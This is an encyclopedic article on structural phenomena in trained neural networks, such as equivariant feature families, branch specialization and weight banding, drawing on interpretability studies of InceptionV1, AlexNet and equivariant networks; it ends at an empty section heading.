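# Structural phenomena in neural networks: recurring patterns larger than neurons and circuits

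## Neurons, circuits and patterns at larger scale

A structural phenomenon is a pattern in a trained neural network's features or weights at a scale larger than a single neuron or small circuit. Researchers, most of them at OpenAI, introduced the term in a series of articles in the online machine learning journal Distill in 2020 and 2021. They described three such patterns in image classifiers. In equivariance, a network contains many transformed copies of the same feature, such as a curve detector for each orientation, and symmetric weights connect the copies. In branch specialization, features of one kind gather in one of several parallel branches. In weight banding, the weights of the last convolutional layers form horizontal stripes. Researchers had noticed some of these regularities in the early 2010s but had no common name for them. Others have since looked for comparable organization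 in language models, including groups of units that serve one type of task.

Research on structural phenomena is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms people can understand. Most work in the field starts from single neurons and the connections between them.

### Weights, neurons and channels

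A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of neurons. Each neuron outputs one number, called its activation. To compute it, the neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and then usually replaces a negative total with zero, a step known as ReLU. An earlier neuron's activity excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them in small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on a large set of examples.

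Image classifiers often use convolutional layers. A neuron in such a layer takes its inputs from a small window of the previous layer, say 3 by 3 positions, and the layer applies the same weights to every window. One set of weights therefore produces a grid of activations, called a channel, which records how strongly one pattern is present at each position. An input photograph has three channels (red, green and blue), and later layers have hundreds. Interpretability researchers usually count a whole channel as one neuron because all its positions share the same weights.

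The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional table, as Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, set out. One index gives the input channel, one the output channel, and two the relative horizontal and vertical position. If W is the table, a stands for activations and b for biases, then output channel o has this activation at position (x, y):

a(o, x, y) = ReLU( b(o) + Σ W[u, v, i, o] · a(i, x + u, y + v) )

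The sum runs over every input channel i and every offset (u, v) in the window. Fixing i and o leaves a small grid of numbers that one can draw as a picture. The picture shows where in the window the earlier feature has to appear to excite or inhibit the later one.

### InceptionV1

Most of the early work examined a single network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for the 2014 ImageNet competition and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). Programs in the competition sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled images. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven versions of the network, and its five best guesses did not include the right label for 6.67% of the test images.

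The network has 22 layers with weights. It begins with ordinary convolutional layers, followed by nine "Inception modules", each with four parallel branches. One branch applies 1×1 convolutions, which mix channels without combining neighbouring positions. Two others reduce the number of channels, then apply 3×3 or 5×5 convolutions. The fourth takes the largest value in each neighbourhood, then applies a 1×1 convolution. The module stacks the four outputs into one layer. After the ninth module, the network averages each of its 1,024 channels over all image positions (global average pooling), and a final layer turns those averages into scores for the 1,000 categories.

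The first module of InceptionV1, which interpretability researchers call mixed3a, outputs 256 channels on a grid of 28 by 28 positions, and 32 of those channels come from the 5×5 branch. Counting every position separately would give 200,704 units to study in this layer. Researchers can instead treat each channel as one neuron, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, regard as one of their biggest advantages over neuroscientists, who face tens of thousands of shifted copies of each visual feature. Counted by channel, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, and the Distill series began from the idea that a group could go through them one by one.

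The 3×3 convolution just before the first module connects 64 input channels to 192 output channels, so it has 110,592 weights, 576 for each output neuron. The whole network has roughly seven million weights.

### Transformers

Language models mostly use a different architecture, the transformer, which breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector, as it is updated through the layers, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, and the layers communicate only through it. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work independently and move information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer contains ordinary neurons, which process each token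 separately. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream, and their outputs have to overlap. Transformers have no spatial grids of weights to draw. Rotating the entire stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would also leave the model's output unchanged, so there is no special reason to expect the stream's individual coordinates to be meaningful. Elhage and colleagues studied only models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, partly because they had made much less progress in understanding MLP neurons.

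### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curved edge or a floppy ear. Sometimes a single neuron represents the feature, and sometimes a direction does, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, a claim they called speculative.

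Researchers often use feature visualization to find out what a neuron responds to. A program starts from an image of random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Everything in the finished picture is there because it raised the activation, so the picture is evidence of cause as well as correlation. Voss and colleagues liken these pictures to the variable names that a programmer assigns while reverse engineering a compiled program. Like such a name, a picture helps but can leave out part of what the neuron does. Olah and colleagues therefore also collected the photographs that activated a neuron most, drew synthetic test images, and rotated inputs to see whether activity passed from one neuron to the one tuned to the next orientation. They then used the weights to check how earlier features build the neuron and which later features use it, and tested whether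 hand-set weights could imitate it.

That second group of checks depends on circuits, which are sets of features or units and the weighted connections between them that together carry out a computation. One small circuit in the middle of InceptionV1 ends in a neuron that responds to cars. The positive weights from window detectors to this neuron lie near the top of the weight grid, and those from wheel detectors lie near the bottom of theirs, so one can read from the weights that the neuron fires most when windows appear above wheels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a list of features would not be enough here because a feature describes activations in isolation, while behaviour comes from components that interact across layers.

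Olah and colleagues expected to find another clean car detector in the layer after the car neuron, but the network had spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by letting features overlap across neurons. This is possible because a layer of n neurons has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. A later layer can tell cars and dogs apart as long as they seldom appear together. Superposition makes the connections between neurons harder for researchers to interpret. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another neuron with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls such neurons a significant barrier to the original project.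 Sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, later provided a partial remedy.

Researchers can test a proposed circuit by ablation, in which they remove a unit's activation or replace it with another value and see what behaviour changes. If the account of the car circuit is right, removing the wheel detectors should weaken the car neuron's response to cars. Olah and colleagues judge their whole approach by whether someone who understands a circuit can predict what will change when they edit its weights.

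### Structural phenomena

By 2021 the same group saw the small scale of this work as a limitation. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) compared interpretability to anatomy. They wrote that most of the Distill series had studied "tiny little veins", whereas the best-known concepts in anatomy are organs, such as the heart, and organ systems. They asked whether networks contain structures of comparable size, and offered branch specialization, equivariance and weight banding as candidates. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) defined a structural phenomenon as "a larger-scale pattern in the circuits and features of a neural network". They compared their striped layer to a type of tissue that stands out under a microscope. No individual weight in the layer is unusual, so the pattern is visible only in the uniformity of the whole layer.

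Interpreting weights one at a time is impractical in a network with seven million of them, let alone in a large language model with hundreds of billions. Larger patterns could reduce the work, because one explanation might cover a whole family of features or a whole layer. However, nearly all the clear examples come from vision models. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an essay labelled as speculative, Olah (2023) attributes this to superposition, which is extensive in language models and would tend to hide such patterns. Olah hopes that similar structure will be found in language models once researchers can undo superposition.

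Structural analysis differs from work on neurons and circuits in its evidence and its characteristic errors as well as in its scale.

| | Neuron level | Circuit level | Structural level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit studied | One neuron or direction | A few features and the weights between them | A family of features, a branch, a layer or a large group of units |
| Typical question | What makes it fire? | How do earlier features combine to produce this feature or behaviour? | What arrangement do many features or weights share, and what causes it? |
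| Typical evidence | Feature visualization, strongest examples, synthetic inputs | Weight grids, ablation, edited or hand-set weights | Counts compared with chance, weights reduced to a few components, retraining with a changed design or dataset |
| Typical way of being fooled | A convincing label for a meaningless direction | Several incompatible explanations that fit the same behaviour | A grouping that chance, or the architecture alone, would produce |

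At least one experiment has measured how misleading a neuron's label can be. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews this 2021 study of the language model BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a given coordinate. They found one in 80% of the sets for 25 real coordinates and 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, compared with 14% of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Finding a pattern was therefore no evidence that a coordinate was more meaningful than a random direction. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes the problem partly to inspecting only the strongest activations.

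Circuits are less exposed to this mistake because a circuit makes predictions about interventions. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning demonstration in which a dead fish appeared to show neural activity, argues that a record of a network's computation often fits more than one explanation. Several parts of a network may each be sufficient for a behaviour, so ablating one may have little effect. The weights can also mislead. To see how neurons two layers apart interact, researchers multiply the weight tables between them and ignore the ReLU steps. Voss and colleagues show that this method fails for neurons that detect object boundaries by a change between fine and coarse texture, in either direction. Fine texture excites such a neuron in one context and inhibits it in another, and the two effects cancel in the product, which then shows no influence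 even though the actual influence is strong.

Larger structures contain more units, which gives researchers more chances to see a pattern where there is only noise. Voss and colleagues could not rule out that they were "seeing patterns in noise" in the later layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The risk is greater when researchers expect a particular pattern. Olah gives the example of a layer with detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A simple classifier trained on that layer's activations will recognize dog heads well, even if the layer has no dog-head feature. One easy safeguard, which *Position* (2026) recommends for interpretability generally, is to compare the trained network with its own random starting point, because the network did not learn any pattern that was already there before training.

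Studying larger structures also does not guarantee a deeper explanation. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) urge interpretability researchers to adopt neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. A cash register, for example, computes sums, may do so by adding decimal digits with carrying, and is built from gears or silicon. They place much of existing interpretability research at the level of the parts. A stripe pattern across an entire layer also belongs at that level, and researchers who find one still have to work out what the layer uses it for.

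The term "structural phenomenon" also covers unlike things, so good evidence for one lends little support to the others. The differences are easiest to see in the weight table. Equivariance is a wiring pattern in which the grid of weights between two features, once rotated, matches the grid between their rotated copies. Branch specialization concerns which channels end up grouped together. Weight banding is a pattern along the two position indices that recurs across a layer's output channels.

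Equivariance is the least clear example of a structural phenomenon. Olah and colleagues describe it both as a circuit motif, an abstract wiring pattern that recurs across different circuits, and as a structural phenomenon, because a given type of equivariance is often widespread in some layers and rare in others. Olah later defined a motif as a repeating low-level pattern and a structural phenomenon as a large-scale property. By those definitions, one set of rotated weights is an instance of a motif, and the uneven distribution of such sets across layers is a structural phenomenon.

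## Repeated filters and divided layers, 2011 to 2019

Early research on image classifiers found that many filters in the first layer were copies of one pattern at different angles and sizes. It also found that when engineers divided this layer into two halves, each half learned a different kind of filter. Other research measured how a network's activations change when the image is flipped or rotated.

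### Gabor filters

A filter is the set of weights that produces one output channel. In the first layer its inputs are the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so one can print it as a small colour picture. In a trained network, many of these pictures show Gabor filters, which are patches of parallel light and dark stripes that fade out towards the border. Most of the rest are blobs of colour. A Gabor filter responds most to an edge or line at one particular angle, and has this formula:

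g(x, y) = exp( −(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ² ) · cos( 2πx′/λ + φ )

Here x′ and y′ are the pixel coordinates after a rotation by an angle θ. The cosine produces stripes with spacing λ and offset φ, and the exponential makes them fade over a distance σ. γ sets how elongated the patch is. Changing θ rotates the filter, and changing σ and λ together resizes it. Neuroscientists use the same function to model cells in the visual cortex, as in *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics* (2013).

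These filters appear across different datasets and training objectives. According to *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014), they are so common that any other result on natural photographs makes researchers suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) tested networks whose early filters were restricted to Gabor functions. Their accuracy was close to that of standard networks on several datasets, and sometimes higher.

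A network without convolution also has to learn each filter separately at every position. Convolution builds in the shifted copies, but as Olah and colleagues point out, the network still has to learn copies that differ in angle, size or hue.

### Building the copies into a model

Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011), in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, treated this repetition as inefficient. Sparse coding describes each image as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. When trained on photographs, the dictionary consists mostly of edge detectors at many positions, angles and sizes, and the method has to learn each one from its own share of the data.

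Their model learned a single pattern, u, and generated the whole dictionary from it:

w = translate( rotate( scale( u ) ) )

Five numbers specify each copy: a horizontal and a vertical scale, an angle, and a horizontal and a vertical shift. The program drew these numbers at random for each of the m dictionary entries and then kept them fixed. During training it passed the reconstruction error back through every transformation and added up the corrections to u, so an edge anywhere in an image helped improve the shared pattern. u started as random values and became a Gabor filter.

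Bergstra and colleagues compared this model with ordinary sparse coding on 5,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, using dictionaries of 500 to 4,000 entries. The single-pattern model needed about half as many coefficients to reach the same reconstruction error on new images. It learned a 500-entry dictionary in about ten minutes, while the conventional models took a few hours. The larger conventional dictionaries contained many copies of entire training images, a sign that they had too little data. The single-pattern model needed fewer than 100 images to learn a clean edge filter.

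The experiment shows that one template accounts for most of what such a dictionary learns about small images. But the researchers chose the transformations by hand, and the model had only one layer and no variation in hue.

Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended the idea to hidden layers. They began with a property of ordinary convolution. If ψ is a filter, ⋆ is the operation of sliding it over an image f, and R is a rotation by 90 degrees, then

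(R f) ⋆ ψ = R ( f ⋆ (R⁻¹ψ) )

Applying a filter to a rotated image gives the same result as applying the filter, turned the other way, to the original image and then rotating the output. A single channel is therefore not equivariant to rotation. But if a layer contains all four right-angle rotations of a filter, rotating the image by a right angle only rotates and reorders the four output grids. Cohen and Welling noted that the stack of channels in an ordinary network also has this property if the network happens to learn these rotated copies.

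Their own networks were built to contain the copies. Each layer stored one version of a filter and used it to produce a set of four rotations or eight combinations of rotation and reflection. In the first layer, this only requires turning the filter. In later layers, the input arrives in sets of four or eight grids, one for each orientation, so the program has to turn the weights and also reassign them among the orientations. The reassignment is easy to get wrong, and Olah and colleagues recall that in 2012, researchers working without the general formula often made mistakes at the whiteboard about how rotated and shifted features should interact.

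Cohen and Welling tested the design on randomly rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary seven-layer network misclassified 5.03% of the test images, and the version with four rotations misclassified 2.28%, compared with 3.98% for the best earlier method. The error was 3.21% when they kept only the largest of the four responses after every layer, which makes each layer's features insensitive to rotation. Discarding orientation that early loses information about how the parts of a digit are turned relative to each other.

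The design also helped on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where objects are usually upright. Using rotated and reflected copies of each filter cut the error of a 44-layer network from 9.45% to 6.46%, or from 5.61% to 4.94% when the training set also included flipped and shifted images. This suggests the copies are useful even if the data is not fully symmetric. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of symmetry, because Cohen and Welling held the number of weights roughly constant, which gave the symmetric networks two to three times as many channels.

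Theorists then asked which networks could have such a symmetry. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) reviews a 2018 proof by Kondor and Trivedi that a network is equivariant to a group of transformations if and only if it has a convolutional structure for that group. *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* (2018) extended the result to a larger class of networks. These results concern exact symmetry and do not predict how close an ordinary network will come to it through training.

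### AlexNet's two halves

The second regularity resulted from a hardware limit. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described AlexNet, which had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. Their graphics processors (GPUs) had only three gigabytes of memory each, too little for the whole network, so they split each layer's channels evenly between two GPUs. The GPUs exchanged activations only at certain layers, to limit the traffic between them.

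| Convolutional layer | Filters | Window | What each filter reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 (48 per GPU) | 11×11 | The whole colour image |
| 2 | 256 (128 per GPU) | 5×5 | The 48 channels on its own GPU |
| 3 | 384 (192 per GPU) | 3×3 | All 256 channels of layer 2 |
| 4 | 384 (192 per GPU) | 3×3 | The 192 channels on its own GPU |
| 5 | 256 (128 per GPU) | 3×3 | The 192 channels on its own GPU |

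The first two layers are therefore split into two branches. Both take the same image as input, and neither receives the other's activations until the third layer.

Krizhevsky and colleagues printed the 96 first-layer filters. The 48 on one processor were mostly colourless edge and stripe detectors at various angles and spacings, while those on the other were mostly colour filters. The researchers reported that this split occurred "during every run", whatever the random starting weights, although the two processors could swap roles. They attributed it to the restricted connections between the processors.

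The two halves are the same size, receive the same image and draw their starting weights from the same distribution, so the difference between them must develop during training. If the result recurs in every run, it is also not an accident of one set of starting weights. But Krizhevsky and colleagues described it in only a few sentences. They did not report the number of runs or a measure of how colourful a filter was, and they did not explain why limited communication should separate colour from edges in particular. *Branch Specialization* later found the same division after retraining, which makes their report more credible.

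It is also unclear whether the division helped the network. Counting only the top guess, the two-processor version's error rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than that of a one-processor version. But the one-processor version had half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of a larger network. Others soon dropped the division. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a similar network on a single processor and replaced the divided connections with full ones.

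### Measuring what a transformation does

Printed filters show symmetry only where one can print them. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, devised a test that works at any layer. Let φ(x) be a layer's activations for an image x, and let g be a transformation such as a vertical flip. The layer is equivariant to g if there is a map M such that, for every image,

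φ(gx) ≈ M φ(x)

The existence of some map is a weak requirement. If the activations preserve all the information in the image, one could reconstruct the image, flip it and recompute the activations. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore required M to be linear (plus a constant) and the same for every image.

They first tried the method on a hand-designed image description that records the strength of edges at several angles in each small cell. When an image is flipped, the cells swap sides and each angle swaps with its mirror image, so the correct M is known in advance and only reorders the numbers.

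The researchers inserted an extra layer into a trained AlexNet. This layer moved each activation to the position where the image transformation would put it, then recombined the channels within a small neighbourhood. They fed in transformed images and trained only the inserted layer, so that the rest of the network would again classify them correctly. If a linear map can undo the transformation at that depth, the error should fall back to AlexNet's normal 43%.

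| Position of the map | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Rescaling by 0.71 | 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 61% | 75% |
| After layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 45% | 44% |
| After layer 3 | 45% | 46% | 49% | 47% |
| After layer 5 | 44% | 51% | 50% | 53% |

For vertical flips and rotations, the map recovers nearly all the lost accuracy in the early layers and somewhat less in the later ones. Horizontal flips hardly hurt AlexNet even without a map, as expected, since its training images included mirrored copies. Rescaling raised the error to 61% in Lenc and Vedaldi's figures, and the map removed most of the increase, although they say that rescaling also hardly hurts the network.

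They also used the maps to count invariant channels, those that a transformation leaves approximately unchanged. For horizontal flips, the share rose from 54% in the first layer to nearly 100% in the fifth. For vertical flips it fell from 55% to 18%, and for rotations from 44% to 22%. The deeper layers were therefore largely invariant to the horizontal flips used in training, but not to transformations that appeared there rarely or never.

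Cohen and Welling cited this work as evidence that AlexNet learns equivariance spontaneously. That is a fair reading for the layer as a whole, but the experiment does not show that the layer contains families of matching neurons. If every neuron had an exact mirrored partner, each row of M would need only one non-zero entry. When Lenc and Vedaldi fitted M directly to AlexNet's activations for vertical flips, the best setting used 25 per row. Some of the extra entries may only correct small misalignments, but they could also mean that the symmetry is spread across many neurons. The experiment also did not include an untrained network for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the early-layer result depends on learning. Later measures, such as those in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023), count invariant features and equivariant groups of features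 separately, and *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) takes an information-theoretic approach.

Lenc and Vedaldi also joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of AlexNet. Without an adapter, the error was above 99%, because the channels did not correspond. They then trained a linear adapter between the two parts. When both networks had been trained on ImageNet, the error was 43% with only the first layer swapped and 50% with all five convolutional layers swapped. When the other network had been trained to recognize places instead, swapping all five raised the error to 65%. Separately trained networks thus seem to learn much the same early features but arrange them in different channels, while later features depend more on the task.

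### Beyond the first layer

Yosinski and colleagues found a similar gradient. They split ImageNet's categories into two random halves, trained a network on each, and reused one network's early layers for the other half's categories. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, and the fourth to seventh transferred noticeably less well. The change of categories caused only part of that loss. Performance also dropped when they froze a network's own middle layers and retrained the rest on the same categories, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that retraining could not recover.

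These experiments measured how useful or predictable a whole layer was, so they could not show whether its features came in rotated families or gathered in one half of the layer. Researchers had found both patterns in the first layer by looking at the weights. But a filter in AlexNet's second layer has 48 input channels instead of three colours, and its weights cannot be interpreted without knowing what those channels detect. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) states that there is no direct way to show such filters as pixels, and Zeiler and Fergus wrote that visualization was mostly limited to the first layer.

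Zeiler and Fergus used an indirect method, tracing strong activations back to the pixels that caused them. They found corners in the second layer, textures in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. But they displayed a random subset of channels, so rotated or mirrored versions of a detector were easy to miss. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) also criticizes visualization because the interpretation is subjective and usually comes from the people who invented the method.

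So researchers knew of these regularities only in the first layer, largely because that was where they could see them. AlexNet's fourth and fifth layers were also divided between the processors, but nearly a decade later *Branch Specialization* reported no known published work on whether those halves had specialized too.

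## Families of rotated, mirrored and recoloured features, 2020

In December 2020 Olah and colleagues reported that the repetition in first-layer filters continues in the hidden layers of InceptionV1. Many of its neurons detect slightly transformed versions of the same feature, such as a curve at different angles, a spot of colour in different hues, or a dog snout facing left or right. The weights that connect these neurons change correspondingly.

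The researchers call such a set of neurons a family. They found families beyond the first layer by interpreting each layer's weights in terms of what the earlier neurons detect, instead of displaying the weights as pixels. They reported at least some equivariance in every model they had studied that was trained on natural images, although nearly all their examples come from InceptionV1.

### The equation and the ten curve detectors

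Lenc and Vedaldi had tested an approximate form of the usual condition for equivariance, which is that for every transformation g and every input x,

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here f(x) stands for the activations, and the g on the right is the matching operation on them. It plays the same role as the map M in Lenc and Vedaldi's test. In an ordinary convolutional layer, both operations are shifts, apart from the effects of borders and of layers that skip positions.

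For rotation, the main example is a family of ten neurons in the second Inception module, mixed3b. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Let c₁(x) to c₁₀(x) be their activations at one position in image x, and let g rotate the image around that position by 36 degrees, a tenth of a full turn. If the detectors were evenly spaced, equivariance would mean

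f(g·x) = ( c₁₀(x), c₁(x), c₂(x), …, c₉(x) )

Rotating the image passes each detector's activation to the next detector, and the last detector's activation to the first. After ten such rotations, the image and the activations are back where they started. Mathematicians call this set of rotations the cyclic group Z₁₀. A group is a set of transformations in which one can combine any two, or undo any one, without leaving the set.

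This is a special case, because Lenc and Vedaldi's maps could also mix the activations of many neurons. Olah and colleagues made the stronger claim that, for some groups of neurons, the map does little more than reorder the list.

### Rotation tests

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested this directly by rotating images that strongly activated one detector and recording the responses of the whole family. Each neuron's response formed a bell-shaped bump around its preferred angle. As one neuron stopped firing another started, and together the bumps covered the full circle.

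Photographs contain much besides curves, so the researchers also drew artificial curves and varied their angle and radius. These drawings raised a detector's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Colour and brightness made little difference. Straight lines produced only a partial response, within a narrow range of angles, and corners produced a stronger response the more rounded they were. The heat maps of these responses also contained thin streaks, where a barely visible change in the drawing altered the activation by several standard deviations, so the detectors are less stable than they appear from their smooth average responses.

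The evidence that the neurons detect only curves is somewhat weaker. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated one of the detectors, neuron 379. Images with a clear or imperfect curve at the right angle accounted for 55% of the neuron's expected activation. The researchers put the rest down to labelling errors and noisy images, and attribution pictures showed faint curves in many images that the labeller had classed as unrelated. The rotation result depends less on whether the neurons detect only curves, because members of a family could respond to the same curve at different angles even if they occasionally responded to something else.

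The equation above is an idealization of this family, because the ten detectors are not evenly spaced. A plot of their responses by angle has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles, partly fill the gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors there, which no single neuron represents.

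In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a set of curve detectors with weights chosen by hand. The responses of these detectors approximated those of the learned ones across a range of angles and radii, which is good evidence that the researchers had understood the main part of the wiring.

### Kinds of family

Rotation is the most thoroughly tested transformation, but Olah and colleagues list several others. Which ones are common depends on the layer.

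| Transformation | Examples in InceptionV1 | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Detectors for curves, lines, edges and changes of texture | Early layers |
| Scale | Circle detectors of many sizes | Across layers, with small circles early and large ones late |
| Hue | Centre-surround detectors, which respond to one colour surrounded by its opposite | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
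| Hue with rotation | Colour contrast detectors, which respond to one colour next to its opposite | Early layers |
| Horizontal reflection | Dog snouts, S-curves, a person beside an animal | Middle layers |

Some rotated families repeat before a full turn. A line looks the same after half a turn, so its detectors need to cover only 180 degrees. A cross-hatched texture repeats after 90 degrees.

Colour contrast detectors vary in two ways at once, and the two interact. Take a neuron that responds to green on the left and purple on the right. Moving both colours halfway around the colour wheel swaps them, and so does rotating the image by half a turn. In symbols,

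(hue + 180°, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180°)

A full set of these detectors therefore needs only half the combinations of hue and angle that one might expect.

Scale fits the equation less well. When a small circle is enlarged, a detector in a later layer responds to it instead, so no single layer contains the whole family. Sizes also do not wrap around as angles do. A circle that keeps growing eventually becomes larger than any neuron's receptive field.

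The shift from rotation to reflection in the middle layers makes sense for photographs, because edges can occur at any angle, but dogs are usually upright and face left about as often as right. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, provide independent evidence that horizontal reflection differs from other transformations. They gave AlexNet images and their mirrored versions, and measured how closely the activations for a mirrored image matched the mirrored activations for the original. In the trained network, the match improved with depth across the convolutional layers. It was weaker for vertical flips and weakest for 90-degree rotations. In an untrained network, the match started higher because random filters have no strong orientation, but it fell below the trained network's level in the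 deeper layers.

Their measure flips each channel's grid but does not swap channels. A pair of detectors, one for left-facing snouts and one for right-facing snouts, would therefore lower the score, even though such a pair is a clear case of what Olah and colleagues describe. The experiment supports a special role for horizontal reflection but does not count mirrored pairs.

Farzmahdi and colleagues also looked for the cause by training networks of one design on photographs of house numbers. Most digits are asymmetric, and the later layers of a network trained on them did not learn to treat mirrored views of an object alike. When they mirrored half the images but kept the labels, so that a backwards 7 still counted as a 7, the later layers did learn this. When they used the same images but made the backwards digits ten separate categories, the effect largely disappeared, so it depends on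 the categories the network is trained to distinguish as well as on the images.

### Weights that transform with the features

Families of neurons would be less useful to researchers if each member had its own unrelated wiring. Olah and colleagues found that the wiring is usually shared too. Convolution reuses the same weights at every position, and the natural families approximately extend this sharing to other transformations. If T rotates, mirrors or recolours a feature, then

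W(a → b) ≈ W( T(a) → T(b) )

For rotations and reflections, T also turns or flips the small grid of weights between the two features. Networks designed to be equivariant, such as Cohen and Welling's, enforce this equality exactly, while InceptionV1 learns it approximately. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, if a network as a whole is equivariant, its weights can be chosen to make every layer equivariant without changing the function it computes.

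The circuits differ according to whether the earlier features, the later features or both come in transformed copies.

**Invariant to equivariant.** The first Inception module, mixed3a, contains fifteen neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other. They often fire where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. Each prefers a particular direction, and together they cover the full 360 degrees. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) considers two ways the network could build them, either by combining earlier neurons that already have a direction or by arranging directionless texture detectors in different ways.

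The weights clearly support the second explanation. The strongest inputs to each of these neurons fall into the same two clusters, one for fine texture and one for coarse. To check this, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns. It produced one combination of earlier neurons for each type of texture. The responses of both combinations to artificial textures depended on how fine the texture was and hardly at all on its angle.

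If K is the grid of weights from the fine-texture combination to a detector that prefers fine texture on the left, the detector turned by an angle θ has approximately these weights:

from fine texture: R_θ K  from coarse texture: −R_θ K

where R_θ rotates the grid. The earlier features stay the same and only their arrangement turns. One possible objection is that the network's design produced the two clusters, because the connections pass through a narrow layer with few channels. But the researchers found similar pairs in networks without that bottleneck. They also found whole families of these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, all about 30% of the way through the layers. There are exceptions to the simple account: at least one of the earlier neurons already has some spatial structure of its own.

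The same kind of circuit also occurs with mirrored features. Two mirrored neurons in InceptionV1 respond to a person beside an animal. Human detectors excite each neuron on the side where the person should be and inhibit it on the other, while dog detectors do the reverse.

The network can also combine an equivariant family of rotated features into an invariant feature, which has no direction. One example is a centre-surround neuron that detects a purple spot on a green background. On the right-hand side of the spot, the boundary has purple to its left, and at the top it has purple below. The neuron therefore takes a positive input from a differently rotated colour contrast detector at each point around the boundary.

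This circuit's weight table is the transpose of the texture circuit's. It connects many rotated inputs to one output, whereas the texture circuit connects one input to many rotated outputs. The grids turn in the same way in both. Sometimes one circuit directly follows the other. For example, InceptionV1 combines general colour detectors and black-and-white detectors into neurons that detect a boundary between the two at various angles, then combines those neurons into a detector for a colourless centre surrounded by colour, or the reverse.

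One rotated family can supply several such features. Short edges that lie along a ring make a circle detector, and the same edges pointing outwards make a detector for diverging lines. Curves that bend around the middle make a circle, while curves that face away from it make a shape the researchers call an evolute. The curve-to-circle wiring recurs at successive layers, combining small curves into small circles and large curves into large ones.

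In a more elaborate case, which Olah and colleagues had described in *Zoom In*, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. The pathways run over three layers and inhibit each other, and the network then combines them into neurons that respond to heads facing either way. These neurons depend on the parts of the head being in the right places for one direction or the other, whereas a simpler solution would respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

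When both layers contain families (equivariant to equivariant), the weight between two members depends on how they are related. Earlier centre-surround detectors excite later ones of the same hue and inhibit those of slightly different hues, while the weights between very different hues are close to zero. Similarly, earlier curve detectors excite later ones of the same orientation, through positive weights that themselves lie along a curve, and inhibit those of the opposite orientation.

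A circuit can also preserve information about rotation while discarding hue. For example, a change of colour across a line excites the line detector and a change of colour along the line inhibits it, whatever the colours are.

### A worked example

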